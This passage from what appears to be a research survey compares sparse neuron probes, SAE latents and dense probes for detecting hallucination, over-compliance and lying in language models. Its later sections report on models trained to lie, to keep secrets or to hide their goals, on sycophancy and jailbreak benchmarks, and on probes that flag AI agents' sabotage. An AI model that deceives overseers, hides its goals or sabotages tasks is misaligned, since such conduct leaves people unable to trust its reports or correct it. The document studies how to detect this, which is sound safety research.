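A search for the smallest probe leaves out redundant neurons. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues propose repeatedly removing the chosen neurons and probing again until the remaining neurons no longer predict the concept. This would give a better estimate of how many neurons carry the concept than the size of the smallest probe that works.

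### Circuits made of neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons for SAE latents too quickly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about what a model uses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that can produce a behaviour while the other units stay at their average values.

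Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To estimate how much a neuron v contributes, Arora and colleagues multiply the change in its activation between the two sentences by the effect of a small change in v on m:

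score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here x is the original sentence and x′ the altered one. They computed these scores on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested them on 40 new pairs by setting every other neuron to its average activation. The result is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the measure with every neuron at its average. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the fully averaged model by 0. The circuit then scores 0.95. They call this score faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than in the discussion of probes.

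They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit to see whether the preference disappears. This test matters for sparse probes because the preference would survive if redundant neurons outside the circuit could also produce it.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. This result depended on two choices of method. Earlier work had measured the output of each feed-forward block, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE latents until Arora and colleagues changed how they calculated ∂m/∂v. The usual method averages it over several steps between the two sentences. Their method, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for each input and needs only one pass. With RelP, the neuron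 circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits.

The team also studied questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

This is strong evidence that some of a model's computation is sparse in neurons, and it includes interventions, which probing lacks. But 200 neurons is far more than the handful that makes a probe easy to read. Grammatical number is also a simple feature with two values, and the main tests used four sentence templates. The circuit explains why the model prefers one verb to the other, but the averaged neurons still supply whatever both sentences have in common.

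### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata also reports results for neurons in general, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

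On this account, most neurons that look mixed started with one meaning and gained related ones during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the model had stored two unrelated things together.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and regards the percentage as a rough guide. The figure also does not clearly contradict the findings about "social security", which concern the early layers of much smaller and older models.

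Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles.

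They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which a judge model could use to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, so, as with the politician probe that has only random words as negatives, this doesn't show that the description can separate the neuron's topic from closely related ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron outputs as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap translated the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream into words, then tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same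 meaning across most layers.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs make it look like a mix of unrelated concepts.

This makes the neuron easier to understand but no better as a detector. A probe reads how active a neuron is, and this one is active on both hacking and the Bible. A hacking probe that used this neuron could raise false alarms on religious text, even though the neuron has a single clear function. The 1% figure describes what a neuron contributes in a particular context, but a probe needs the neuron's activation to mean the same thing wherever the probe is used.

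### Disagreement about clean neurons

Not all researchers at Anthropic share this view of neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on the context. But they assume this at the start of their study of a one-layer model, so it isn't new evidence against the more recent results. Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream, on theoretical grounds. Overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saves. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, all 459,000 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions.

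The most detailed objection is about scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the families of ordinary models without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
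|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model still needs 21.5% of its neurons, much more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in the experts of their model. The 7.8% also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% with a better ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens by type. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

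These counts cover everything a model needs to predict a token, including grammar, topic, style and facts. A larger model may use more neurons because it tracks more concepts, each still stored in a few neurons. The counts do show that "sparse" can mean hundreds of thousands of active neurons, too many for a person to read.

### From clean neurons to harmful intent

Even if every neuron responded to only one thing, an abstract concept could still need many neurons. Suppose a model has 40 neurons that each perfectly detect one kind of harmful request, such as phishing or building a bomb, and that all 40 kinds are equally common. A probe on eight of these neurons would catch 20% of harmful requests and have an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe on all 40 would be perfect. If the training data contained only eight of the kinds, the 8-sparse probe would also look perfect unless someone tested it on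 the others. A dense probe trained on the same data would probably do no better, because the data would give no signal for putting weight on the other 32 neurons.

A model's knowledge of a fact seems to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person can interpret each neuron, but a probe on only a few of them would miss much of what the model uses.

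There is also reason to expect a dedicated neuron for harmful intent, since it applies to a whole prompt, as French does, and chat models need to recognise it to refuse. But almost every token in a French passage depends on the language, while harmful intent matters mainly when the model decides how to respond. Experiments on the Pythia models can't settle the question, because those models weren't trained to refuse requests.

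The companion study by Shone and Dunlap provides more direct evidence. They chose neurons for harmful text without labels, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the words its output promotes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So models do have neurons related to harm. The trained classifiers could do better because the rest of the signal is spread over other neurons, or because labels help them choose their inputs and weights. A k-sparse probe trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Harmful text is also a broader category than harmful intent, since a news report can describe violence without asking for help with it.

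The general results about clean neurons may not carry over to such prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the findings of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues depend on the texts they sampled, and calls for tests on nonsense, unusual token sequences and jailbreaks. Average loss can hide damage on these prompts. If one token in a thousand came from a harmful request and the loss on those tokens doubled, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.1%. Removing weak activations could therefore destroy most of a model's ability to recognise such requests while staying well within the 2.9% budget.

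## Is there a small set of neurons for hallucination?

A language model hallucinates when it gives a false answer that sounds plausible. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones, and that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour. Several groups have since tested the claim for detection, localisation and use, which makes it the most closely examined case of a sparse probe on neurons.

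### From trivia answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues started from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered each question ten times, with some randomness. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words containing the answer, so that the probe could treat filler such as "The answer is" separately.

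The probe's inputs are not raw activations but a measure called CETT, which compares what one neuron writes to the residual stream with what its whole layer writes:

CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼ dⱼ‖ / ‖Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ‖

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j, dⱼ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds, and the sum covers every neuron in the layer. Contributions can cancel, so the result is not quite a share. If one neuron adds three units in some direction and another subtracts two, the layer's output is one unit and the neurons score 3 and 2. CETT also ignores sign, so a neuron scores the same whether it adds or subtracts its vector.

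Each answer gives two training examples, one averaged over the answer words and one over the remaining words. Only the answer words of wrong answers count as positive, so 1,000 of the 4,000 examples are positive. Gao and colleagues chose this labelling to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to fluent text in general, but it may not exclude all of them. If a neuron is active on the answer words of every answer, right or wrong, then half the examples where it is active are positive, compared with a quarter of all examples. The probe can therefore give the neuron a positive weight even though its activity doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

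The last step fits an L1-regularised probe to all the neurons and keeps those with positive weights, the H-neurons. To set the penalty's strength, Gao and colleagues maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons switched off. The second term favours neurons that can be switched off without worsening the model's answers, which affects how to interpret the later interventions.

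### Accuracy on six models

The test used one answer per question. Besides TriviaQA, it covered web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist (NonExist), such as an invented medicine. The table gives the accuracy of the H-neuron probe in per cent, then the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
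|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

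The probes use very few neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe used about nine of 459,000 neurons and reached 66% on biomedical questions after training only on trivia. But on questions about invented entities, the same probe scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the probes as effective on fabricated questions in general.

Random neurons are a weak baseline for a claim about sparsity. Beating nine random neurons shows that the selection method works, but not that nine neurons hold most of the available signal. Showing that would require a dense probe on the same answers, which Gao and colleagues did not report. The NonExist data also calls for caution, because about 160 random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9% on it. This may be because a correct response to such a question is a refusal, which reads very differently from a confident answer.

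Gao and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining them, to the base versions of the models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The AUROC stayed above chance for all six models, so at least part of what the probes detect was present before that training.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. They expected the effects to go beyond factual errors. On their view, a model that invents an answer is doing what the user seems to want at the expense of the truth, a tendency they call over-compliance. Four benchmarks measured it:

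- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats, and counts how often the model accepts it.
- FaithEval gives the model a passage containing false information and counts how often the model answers accordingly.
- A sycophancy test replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one.
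- A jailbreak test wraps 390 forbidden questions in wording meant to get around refusals and counts harmful responses.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so tripling the activations added about five or six points. Some curves were not monotonic; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell.

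Gao and colleagues describe no control in which they scaled random neurons, so general damage to the model could also explain their results. A slightly damaged model might accept a false premise, abandon a correct answer or fail to refuse a request, and three of the four benchmarks would count these failures as compliance. The results on FaithEval are more convincing, because the model has to find the answer in a passage and damage should make it worse at that. None of the four benchmarks measures how often the model hallucinates on ordinary factual questions, the behavior the probe learned to detect.

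### Five diagnostics

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, repeated the procedure on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and its medical variant, MedGemma. It added five diagnostics for claims about small sets of neurons: correlation with other neurons, stability across samples, agreement with a dense probe, the effect of intervening on them compared with random neurons, and overlap across datasets and models.

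The detection result replicated. In Gemma 3, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ, and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on all three. Cavus and colleagues say that some of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare how far AUROC is above 0.5 with the original gap in accuracy over random neurons, which is on a different scale. They also labeled answers differently, using a string-matching judge that counted refusals as wrong, so a question that the model always declined to answer could be labeled a hallucination.

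Of the 22 selected neurons in Gemma 3, 19 have a correlation above 0.7 with their most similar neuron outside the set. An L1 penalty selects somewhat arbitrarily among such similar neurons, so another list might have worked as well. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, and this comparison doesn't test whether the partner detects hallucinations equally well. Some of the correlation also comes from the label itself. Assuming normal distributions, two neurons that each separated the classes as well as the whole BioASQ probe does would have a correlation of about 0.65 even if nothing else linked them. It would help to know how many unselected neurons have equally close partners.

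**Stability.** They refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples, each drawn from the training examples with repeats, and compared the resulting lists by their Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. The averages were 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Two lists of ten with an index of 0.47 share six or seven neurons. That is far more than expected by chance among 348,160 candidates, but about a third of the list changes from one sample to the next. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a similar average, 0.467, across 60 probes that they retrained with different random seeds. Bootstrap samples reuse the same questions, so new questions would probably change the lists more.

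**Agreement with a dense probe.** Cavus and colleagues trained an L2-regularised probe on the same inputs and compared its highest-weighted neurons with the same number selected by the L1 probe. The two sets shared one of ten neurons on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. The low overlap is consistent with a signal spread across many neurons, since the L2 probe would then give each one only a small weight. It doesn't show which set is closer to the model's own representation. The comparison is strict, since on TriviaQA an L1-selected neuron that the L2 probe ranked eleventh out of 348,160 would count as a disagreement.

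The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Three neurons from the Gemma TriviaQA list also appeared in the MedGemma BioASQ list. The best candidate for a shared role is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which recurred across both datasets and models. The reported p-values are very small, but they assume that each list is a random draw from all the model's neurons, under which even one shared neuron gives p = 0.0001. A method that merely preferred neurons active on answer words would also produce very small p-values.

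Despite the small overlap, every probe transferred to the other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3. These figures come from separate runs and differ slightly from those above.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes work on each other's data without sharing any neurons, which is good evidence that different neurons carry related information. All three probes do best on BioASQ, so something about that dataset may make wrong answers easy to spot. AUROC also doesn't show whether a probe's threshold works on other datasets. At its original threshold, the BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, no better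 than guessing, so anyone using it on new questions would have to reset the threshold.

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic thresholds, such as a Jaccard index of 0.7, are matters of judgement. Five resamples give only a rough estimate of stability, and two models from the same family can't show how general the pattern is.

### What a fall in accuracy means

In the remaining diagnostic, an intervention, Cavus and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero and measured how many questions the model then answered correctly. As a control, they did the same to random neurons from the same layers.

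| | Unchanged model | H-neurons off | Random neurons off | H-neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

They conclude that the causal claim holds because the drop from the unchanged model is statistically significant in both rows. But that test doesn't compare removing H-neurons with removing random ones. With 500 questions, the Gemma 3 figures correspond to 248 correct answers for the unchanged model, 236 without the H-neurons and 241 without the random neurons, so the two interventions differ by only five questions. In MedGemma, removing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as removing the H-neurons, though in the opposite direction.

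A bigger problem is that switching these neurons off lowered accuracy. If they caused hallucinations, switching them off should make false answers rarer, and accuracy should rise or stay level. The over-compliance reading could still hold if the model became more cautious. For example, if it went from 248 correct and 252 false answers to 236 correct answers, 200 false ones and 64 refusals, accuracy would fall to 0.472 while hallucinations dropped by about a fifth. But 236 correct and 264 false answers would give the same accuracy with more hallucinations than before. Only separate counts of false answers and refusals could distinguish these cases. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, which looks more like mild damage than like a control for truthfulness.

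Differences in method may have contributed. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights and tuned the penalty partly to protect TriviaQA performance. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight and fixed the penalty in advance. If some of these weights were negative, those neurons were more active on correct answers, and accuracy would probably fall without them. Cavus and colleagues did not test the model's other abilities after the intervention, and they call such tests the most important next step.

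### Random neurons and dense probes

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared how well selected and random neurons predict hallucination on medical questions. They tested sets of different sizes in four models, using one layer's activations just before the answer begins. The selected neurons did better only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. In BioMistral, a probe on 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for a probe on the whole layer. An L1-regularised probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, so an L1 penalty doesn't always select a small set.

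Part of this widespread signal may have little to do with hallucination. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets of very different difficulty. The model Meditron got 74% of the questions wrong on one exam dataset and 5% on an automatically generated one. A probe could therefore score well by recognising which dataset a question came from, and almost any few hundred neurons can probably do that. Meditron's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled data but only 0.61 and 0.58 on the two exam datasets separately. Llama-3.1-8B's probe did better, with an AUROC of at least 0.78 on each dataset.

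*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing questions about the same kind of fact, one the model answered correctly and one it got wrong. It also included the missing dense probe. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked neurons by the difference in class means, weighted by how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream. They kept as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neuron probe and the dense probe had the same number of inputs.

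| Probe input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream, final layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

At this size, the probe did slightly worse with selected neurons than with randomly chosen ones. The lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance, so not every neuron carries the signal, but so many do that a large random sample includes plenty of them.

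Small sets gave a different result. Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained new probes on the top 4 to 256 neurons from this ranking, using TriviaQA answers, and compared each set with 250 random sets from the same layers. The selected neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. A probe on 16 of them even beat the linear probe on the final residual stream. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the advantage was smaller, and there was none in Qwen.

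This is better evidence for sparse detection than the original comparison with random neurons alone, but the linear probe on the final layer is a fairly weak baseline. On TriviaQA, a small neural network reading the same residual-stream activations in Mistral raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.826, so the linear probe missed much of the information in them. Selection seems to find efficient neurons for a small detector, which is useful, but the same information is available from many other neurons.

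### Other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether H-neuron probes work beyond question answering. They trained probes in five models on TriviaQA and on legal, financial, scientific, moral and programming tasks, then tested each probe on every task. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

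A simpler explanation is that many of these tasks have only a few possible answers. In the financial task, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the programming task, it decides whether code has a security flaw. If a model's mistakes on code are mostly "yes" answers, a probe can do well by detecting "yes". The same probe would score below chance on a task where the mistakes are mostly "no". Some probes did score below chance, such as one trained on code in the model Nemotron, which scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute such scores to opposed mechanisms in the model. The best transfer was between law and science, which they explain by shared forms of reasoning, but both tasks are multiple-choice. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

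These results rule out using an H-neuron probe as a general hallucination detector without retraining it. They are compatible with the better transfer in Gemma 3, where all three datasets asked for facts.

### Further interventions

Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off H-neurons in three models and measured the hallucination rate. The change of 0.19 percentage points was not statistically significant, and tripling the activations had no clear effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons most associated with hallucination in one layer of each medical model. Steering had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated examples and could have missed a real effect. If many neurons carry the same signal, it would also survive the loss of a few, so these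 null results don't rule out that the model uses the information.

The main positive result concerns invented citations. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B for references in computer science and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI separately. They fitted an elastic net on 20 random halves of the data, instead of a single L1 fit, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. They again kept only positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field out of 1.77 million, and none when they shuffled the labels. Repeating the fit makes the list more stable but can miss neurons that nearly duplicate each other. If each run selected only one of two such neurons, each might appear in about half the runs, and both would fall below the 60% threshold. The elastic net reduces this risk because it tends to keep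 both.

When Chen and colleagues switched off the title neurons, title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, and when they switched off the author neurons, author accuracy rose from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. These results fit the idea of hallucination neurons, but switching off the year and venue neurons lowered accuracy in those fields. The test also covered only about 100 references per condition, and the comparison with random neurons gave p = 0.062.

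The effects were not specific to each field either. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, but so did amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, and switching off the year neurons raised it to 23.2%. A six-point gain in one field's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the field's neurons cause its errors. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. There was no matching test with amplified random neurons.

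The claim about over-compliance has held up better. In a replication on Gemma-3-4B, published on a personal blog, Nguyen found 38 neurons that detected hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy. Amplifying them increased compliance with false passages in FaithEval by 6.3 percentage points, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. The replication's progress report, *Progress* (March 2026), lists eight random sets for this control and three for a similar one on FalseQA. Gao and colleagues did not include a random-neuron comparison. Nguyen's result suggests that the neurons do affect how readily the model complies with a prompt, at least in Gemma-3-4B.

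The original jailbreak test cut each response off after 256 tokens. When the replication allowed 5,000 tokens, amplifying the neurons no longer increased the number of harmful responses, although it made the harmful ones more severe.

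## Do sparse readouts detect lies and false statements better than dense ones?

Hallucination probes are meant to detect false answers, whether or not the model has information that contradicts them. Lie detection is harder because it also depends on what the model believes. In direct comparisons, probes on SAE latents have done about as well as probes on dense activations or slightly worse. The choice of training data has affected performance far more than the choice between latents and dense activations.

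### Truth, belief and lying

Suppose one model believes, correctly, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and another believes that Sydney is.

| Model's belief | Model's answer | Is the answer true? | Does the model believe it? | Is the model lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No | Yes, if lying depends only on belief |

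If a training set contains only the first two rows, truth, belief and honesty all give the same labels, and a probe could learn any of them. Datasets of well-known facts are mostly like this. Belief and lying also differ when a model reads a false sentence that someone else wrote, since it can disbelieve the sentence without lying.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes are false, even if they are objectively true, as in the last row. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and it excludes misleading statements that the model believes are true. As evidence of belief, they accept a clear statement of the fact earlier in the conversation, the model's answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or training that the model could only have done well on by learning the fact.

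It is hard in practice to establish what a model believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models the same questions with and without pressure to lie, then had GPT-5 review the apparent lies, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie for such tests did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier results from those models, good or bad, are hard to interpret.

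A detector can also pass many tests by checking facts. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest with a detector that relied mainly on a second, smaller model to check the suspect model's claims. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926 from the text alone, and 0.945 with access to the suspect model's internals. Fact-checking can't help when the lie is about the model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models that had been trained to have hidden goals about both their real goals and ones they didn't have. Their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for the worst.

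### Dense activations and SAE latents

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, expected SAE latents to isolate deception more cleanly than dense activations. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark:

- In Convincing Game, the model has instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
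- In Gender Secret, a model trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, although it gives the right one in a harmless context.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous that it does know how to do.

The study used seven types of probe, including logistic regression and a mass-mean probe, whose direction runs from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. Truth2D first reduces the activations to two directions, meant to separate truth from negation. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations. The truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) adds products of pairs of activations, so it isn't linear.

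The two remaining probes use the model's activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The follow-up probe is trained on the same data as the others, while the upper-bound probe is trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half.

Moustafa and colleagues compared dense activations with SAE latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 latents. The table gives the AUROC on dense activations, then on SAE latents.

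| Probe | Convincing Game | Harm-Pressure Choice | Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Gender Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| Mass-mean | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.44 / 0.45 |
| Truth2D | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
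| TPC | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Follow-up | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Upper-bound | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.78 |

Without the upper-bound probe, the average is 0.50 for dense activations and 0.49 for SAE latents. Neither input gives a working lie detector outside Convincing Game, so these rows are weak evidence about which is better. The upper-bound row is more informative. Its averages are almost equal, at 0.77, which suggests that the SAE keeps nearly all the information a linear probe can use here.

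Moustafa and colleagues see a possible benefit of SAE latents on the two harm-pressure sets, but AUROC rises there by only 0.01, for two probes on one of the sets. The clearest gain is for the mass-mean probe on Convincing Game.

Moustafa and colleagues describe no limit or sparsity penalty on how many latents a probe may use, so the comparison tests sparse activations rather than sparse weights. A k-sparse probe on the same latents could do better or worse.

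### Training data against probe form

The upper-bound probe is best compared with the follow-up probe, since both read the activations after the follow-up question. On dense activations, training on the test distribution raises the average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.77. Using SAE latents instead of dense activations changes each of these averages by less than 0.02. The gap between the two probes was even larger in another model, Mistral Small 3.1. On Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the follow-up probe at the deeper of two layers scored 0.12 and the upper-bound probe scored 0.95.

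However, the upper-bound probe may be detecting something other than lies. In Gender Secret and Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the lies are denials of knowledge. A probe trained on half of such a set could do well by recognising denials, and would then misclassify honest denials as lies. The results show that a linear probe can separate the classes within each set, but not that a single direction represents lying in all four.

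An AUROC of 0.12 means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial under safety pressure. The probe could also have learned a feature that is more common in the training data's honest answers than in its denials, such as a confident, detailed style. EleutherAI found similar reversals on at least one unfamiliar dataset for each of the five linear probes it tested.

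More varied training data doesn't always help. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, training on all three types of lie together was never the best option. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and adding more types to the training data did not close the gap.

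Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with much more data. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and their probes' ability to detect sabotage by AI agents was still improving when they used all the training data. They compared four types of probe, none of them sparse, ranging from ensembles of linear probes to a small transformer. In most of the larger models, the four types had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble scored 0.89 and the two probes that read many tokens and layers together scored 0.98. The task was also different, because the probes read the model's reply to a question about whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for.

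### Deception latents

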